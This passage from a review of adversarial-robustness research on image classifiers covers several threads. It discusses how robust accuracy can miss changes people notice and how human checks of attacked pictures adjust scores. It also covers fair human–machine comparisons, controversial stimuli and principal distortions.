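They next gave the successful pictures to several networks. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label for 33 per cent of them. A network adversarially trained at that budget gave it for none. The sample was small, because only 21 of the pictures made by program had changed the human label, but every robust network in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. The team also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets. The larger the budget, the more often the network missed changes that people noticed. Even networks trained with budgets below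 0.1 missed these changes more often than an ordinary network did.

Even a network with mathematically proven robustness often disagreed with people about the altered digits. It had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a budget of 0.4. As the proof would suggest, it gave 96 of the 100 digits altered by program their original labels, but it agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the digits altered by hand, agreement was 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, and people gave many of the altered digits different ones.

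Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the way experimenters measure distance. In one example, they replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was invisible. A network that ignores all changes of this size will therefore also ignore the pineapple.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as learning to classify the pictures. It would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to other pictures of goldfinches than to pictures of anything else, and anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

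A network can ignore changes that matter and still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an "8", but it is a fairly good clue in this collection, where the digits are all centred and straightened. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 cannot change it much. Like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, these overly robust features predict the label on ordinary pictures, but people don't use them to decide what a picture shows.

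These experiments used simple black-and-white digits and changes that anyone can see, so they do not show that the same thing happens with the smaller changes normally allowed for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other task had networks that resisted such large changes. They cite an experiment by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, reliably misled people labelling pictures from that collection.

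### Counting both kinds of mismatch

A small example shows how much robust accuracy can leave out. Suppose an experimenter collects 200 pairs of pictures, each with an original that the model labels correctly and an altered copy. People give both pictures the same label in 100 of the pairs and different labels in the other 100. The model gives different labels in 30 of the first 100 pairs and the same label in 40 of the second 100.

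| | People group the pair | People separate the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Model groups the pair | 70 | 40 |
| Model separates the pair | 30 | 60 |

The model divides the pictures as people do in 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 pairs, or 65 per cent. A test of robust accuracy assumes that every altered copy keeps its label, so it includes only the pairs that people group. The model scores 70 per cent on those because it wrongly separates 30 of them. The 40 pairs that it wrongly groups have no effect on the score.

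Now suppose that adversarial training reduces the first kind of mismatch from 30 to 10 but raises the second from 40 to 65. The score rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but agreement with people falls from 130 pairs to 90 + 35 = 125. An experimenter who reported only robust accuracy would describe this as a large improvement.

The result is worse if some of the pairs that people separate fall within the budget and the experimenter, not noticing, scores them by the original label too. If all 100 were in the test, the 40 pairs that the model wrongly groups would count as successes and the 60 that it rightly separates would count as failures. The model would score (70 + 40)/200, or 55 per cent, and could raise its score by agreeing with people less.

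### Asking people about the attacked pictures

The simplest remedy is to show people the altered pictures and ask what they see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after training a network for CIFAR-10. The network labelled 93.68 per cent of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, it labelled 73.71 per cent correctly, which was then a record, up from about 71 per cent. It mislabelled the other 2,629 pictures.

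Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a commercial AI model, labelled these pictures and recorded their confidence as high or low. The team accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 failed this test. Some had become too unclear to recognise. For 39 per cent of those that failed, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

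Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, so about a quarter of its apparent failures were not departures from human labels. The other 1,902 were real failures, on pictures that people could still recognise.

The team also estimated that people would average 90.46 per cent on the whole test, assuming they got every picture right that the network did. But the attack was designed to fool the network, so this figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them. There were only three raters, and as members of the team they knew the purpose of the study. The rule for validity was also a matter of judgement, and a stricter one would have rejected more pictures.

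Bartoldson and colleagues compare the human figure with a forecast based on networks of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The curve they fitted to the results levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then in use. The two figures match, which fits the idea that invalid pictures set the limit, but the curve extends far beyond any network the team trained.

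The share of invalid pictures probably depends on the network under attack. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations from ordinary networks had very little effect on people, while those from adversarially trained networks often changed what people saw. An ordinary network might fail on nearly every picture at 8/255, but people would still recognise almost all of them. As networks improve, people are more likely to share the failures that remain, so the standard score understates the performance of the best networks most.

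The adversarially trained ResNet50 in Crawford and colleagues' 2026 experiments scored below this record, at 61.6 per cent with the same budget, but they trained it to study its errors, not to compete for a record. Bartoldson and colleagues' check would be worth repeating for any network that scores high enough for invalid pictures to matter.

### When a departure is an error

Whether a model's departure from human labels is a fault depends on what someone wants from the model. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell the two kinds of animal apart by traces, invisible to people, that the cameras leave in the pictures.

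Suppose a website uses this network to keep wild animals out of a gallery of pets. The people who run it have decided what counts as a pet, and their decision is the specification. If the network rejects a dog because a professional photographed it, that is an error, and it is no less of a problem for the user if the cause was a real pattern in the training pictures rather than an artefact of the camera or an accident in one network's weights. The cause does matter for fixing the error, which is one reason Crawford and colleagues want evaluations to separate bugs from attacks on non-robust features.

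The specification is the class that people define, which can differ from the label they would give. For example, doctors define what it means to have a disease, but a laboratory test may show that they were wrong about a patient. A network whose output matches the test result rather than the doctors' diagnosis meets the specification. For a photograph of a panda with a faint perturbation, the defined class and the label are the same, because people see a panda and the photograph is of one.

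A psychologist might use the same network as a model of how people recognise animals. Every departure from people's answers then counts against it, even when the network is right and people are wrong. If people mistake a tame fox for a wild one, a good model of human vision should make the same mistake. The network that relies on camera traces would be a poor model even if it scored higher than any person, because people don't use those traces to recognise animals.

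Examining the departures instead of just counting them could lead to discoveries. The traces could reveal how different groups of people take photographs, which nobody had set out to study. Similarly, ophthalmologists learned new signs of a patient's sex from a network that could detect more in a retina than they could. But most departures will turn out to be bugs or artefacts. To identify the exceptions, a researcher needs evidence from outside the network, such as a measurement of the retina or a record of which camera took each picture.

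Disputes about adversarial examples often mix these purposes. Buckner's suggestion that a network's answer may not be a mistake is reasonable if the aim is discovery. But when a car misreads a road sign, the answer is still wrong, because people define what the sign means.

### Fair comparison and deployment

When a network is compared with the human mind, a difference in behaviour may not reveal a difference in what each can do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this point from psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, seem to know that objects fall, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one that rests on a surface. They still drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, apparently because they cannot yet control their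 hands.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. One is to give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they blurred pictures the way the eye does. Another is to give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a network's list of labels.

The third way is to adapt the task to people and models separately. In one experiment that Firestone describes, the experimenters chose small pieces of photographs to suit people. People could recognise the object until the piece shrank below a certain size, when they suddenly failed, while networks got gradually worse on the same pieces. This seemed to show that networks recognise objects differently, but when another team chose pieces to suit a network, it showed the same sudden drop. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in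 humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives a case study of how this kind of human bias can affect the interpretation of results.

A difference between models and people is more likely to be real if it survives a fair comparison. In Firestone's example, nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. Neither low visual acuity nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure. Even so, it may reflect those nine networks more than convolutional networks in general. In a case study of visual reasoning, Funke and colleagues found that feedback connections might not be necessary for the task, contrary to earlier suggestions.

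By Firestone's argument, the panda image does not show that the network has alien categories. The perturbation is too faint for people to see, and they might respond to it as the network does if they could. This is a good objection to hasty claims about the mind, but a classifier in use that has the right category and fails to apply it will still give the wrong answer, just as a baby who understands gravity will still break a cup. Firestone does not deny this, and distinguishes his question from the engineering goal of building such machines.

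The relevant limits on changes to an image are those that apply where people use the system, rather than those that would make a fair comparison with humans. A system that receives images only through a camera has to resist only changes that survive printing, lighting and the camera's lens. A system that accepts uploaded files must also resist changes that would not survive those conditions.

Language models raise the same issue with changes that people can see. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the options are labeled with letters but wrongly when they are labeled with numbers. A reader notices the new labels but regards the two versions as the same question. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide what a model is able to do, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies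 the distinction between performance and competence to language models. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has the relevant knowledge could reasonably give it credit for the version it got right. But a person who relies on its answers needs it to treat both versions alike, so a test for that purpose should ask every question in several layouts and count the answers that change.

### Pictures on which two models disagree

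Golan and colleagues developed a test that does not rely on the assumption behind robust accuracy. They first search for a controversial stimulus, a picture to which two models give clearly different labels, and then ask people what it shows. Because the labels differ, at least one of the models must disagree with people's answer.

To find a picture that model *A* calls a 7 and model *B* calls a 3, the search starts from random noise and changes it step by step to raise the score

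$$c(x) = \min\{\, p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7) \,\} .$$

Here *p_A*(7) is the probability that model *A* gives to the presence of a 7, and the other probabilities are defined in the same way. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only when all of them are high. If *A* gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while *B* gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues accepted pictures with a score of at least 0.75.

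The first experiment compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. It used 20 controversial pictures for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in all, plus 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit, and they could rate several digits as likely, or none. The second experiment compared seven models of CIFAR-10, using 420 controversial pictures, 60 ordinary ones and 30 people. The team then repeated this experiment with new controversial pictures and 30 more people.

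When both models were ordinary classifiers, the pictures usually meant nothing to people. The two networks classified what looked like noise as different digits, both with high confidence, which is evidence against both. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned more than how to tell the classes apart. The best model for digits used a separate network to learn what pictures of each digit look like, then picked the digit whose network best accounted for the new picture. The best model for CIFAR-10 combined this approach with ordinary classification, and adversarially trained networks came second.

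No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. The models also ranked differently when Golan and colleagues considered only ordinary pictures. The model that had been best for digits did worse than the ordinary classifiers, and the best for CIFAR-10 was an ordinary network first trained on ImageNet. A model can therefore draw its boundaries much as people do on strange pictures and still predict people's ratings less well than other models on familiar ones, so tests need both kinds of picture.

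The method detects both kinds of mismatch in the earlier table. A model that classifies noise as a 7 groups it with real sevens, which people would not do, and a model that misclassifies a 7 that people recognise separates images that people group together. The method cannot find a mistake that all the models share, because no two of them would disagree about it. It would therefore miss a category that networks had in common and people lacked, unless one of the models in the comparison also lacked it.

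### Distortions that models notice differently

Researchers use controversial stimuli to compare the labels that models give. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how strongly models respond to small changes, whether or not any label changes. For a given photograph, the method looks for two faint distortions, *u* and *v*, that make a set of models disagree as much as possible about which change is larger.

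They describe each model near the photograph by a matrix *J_n*, which gives the rate at which each of the model's activations changes with each pixel value. The length of *J_n u* is then the model's sensitivity to the distortion *u*. The method finds the pair that maximises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (r_n - \bar r)^2 , \qquad r_n = \log \frac{\|J_n u\|}{\|J_n v\|} ,$$

where *N* is the number of models and *r̄* is the average of the *r_n*. If one model's activations move by 8 units for *u* and 2 for *v*, its *r* is log 4, or about 1.39. A model with the opposite sensitivities has an *r* of −1.39, so the pair separates the two well. Random distortions separated the team's models hardly at all.

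To test a model against human vision, an experimenter adjusts the strengths of the two distortions until the model responds equally to both. If the model matches human vision, people should find them equally visible. Feather and colleagues tried this on four simple models of the first stages of vision. When they set the strengths using the simplest or the most complete model, both distortions were visible. With either of the other two, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible. Feather and colleagues judged visibility by looking at the pictures themselves and left a proper experiment to future work.

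The method's main advantage is that people need to judge very few pictures. An earlier method required two distortions for every model, so 16 models would need 32. Another required two for every pair of models, or 240 for the same 16. With principal distortions, an experimenter could test two, discard the half of the models that fit people worst, and compute two more for the rest. After four rounds, which use eight distortions in total, one model would remain.

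Feather and colleagues also applied the method to image classifiers, using 100 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in detailed or textured areas, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas such as a clear sky. Adversarial training changed this, but training on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely more on shape, did not. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions of both networks, the distortions separated the models by training rather than design. Most layers of the ordinary networks responded more to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones responded more to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

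This result fits the other evidence that adversarial training makes networks less responsive to faint noise, but without human data it cannot show which networks are closer to people. The calculation is also exact only for extremely small distortions, and a network's response may be different at 4/255. Most importantly, the calculation measures which images a model tells apart, not which ones it groups together. A model could be exactly as sensitive to both distortions as people are and still classify a patch of noise as a bear, and an experimenter would need a method such as model metamers to detect this.
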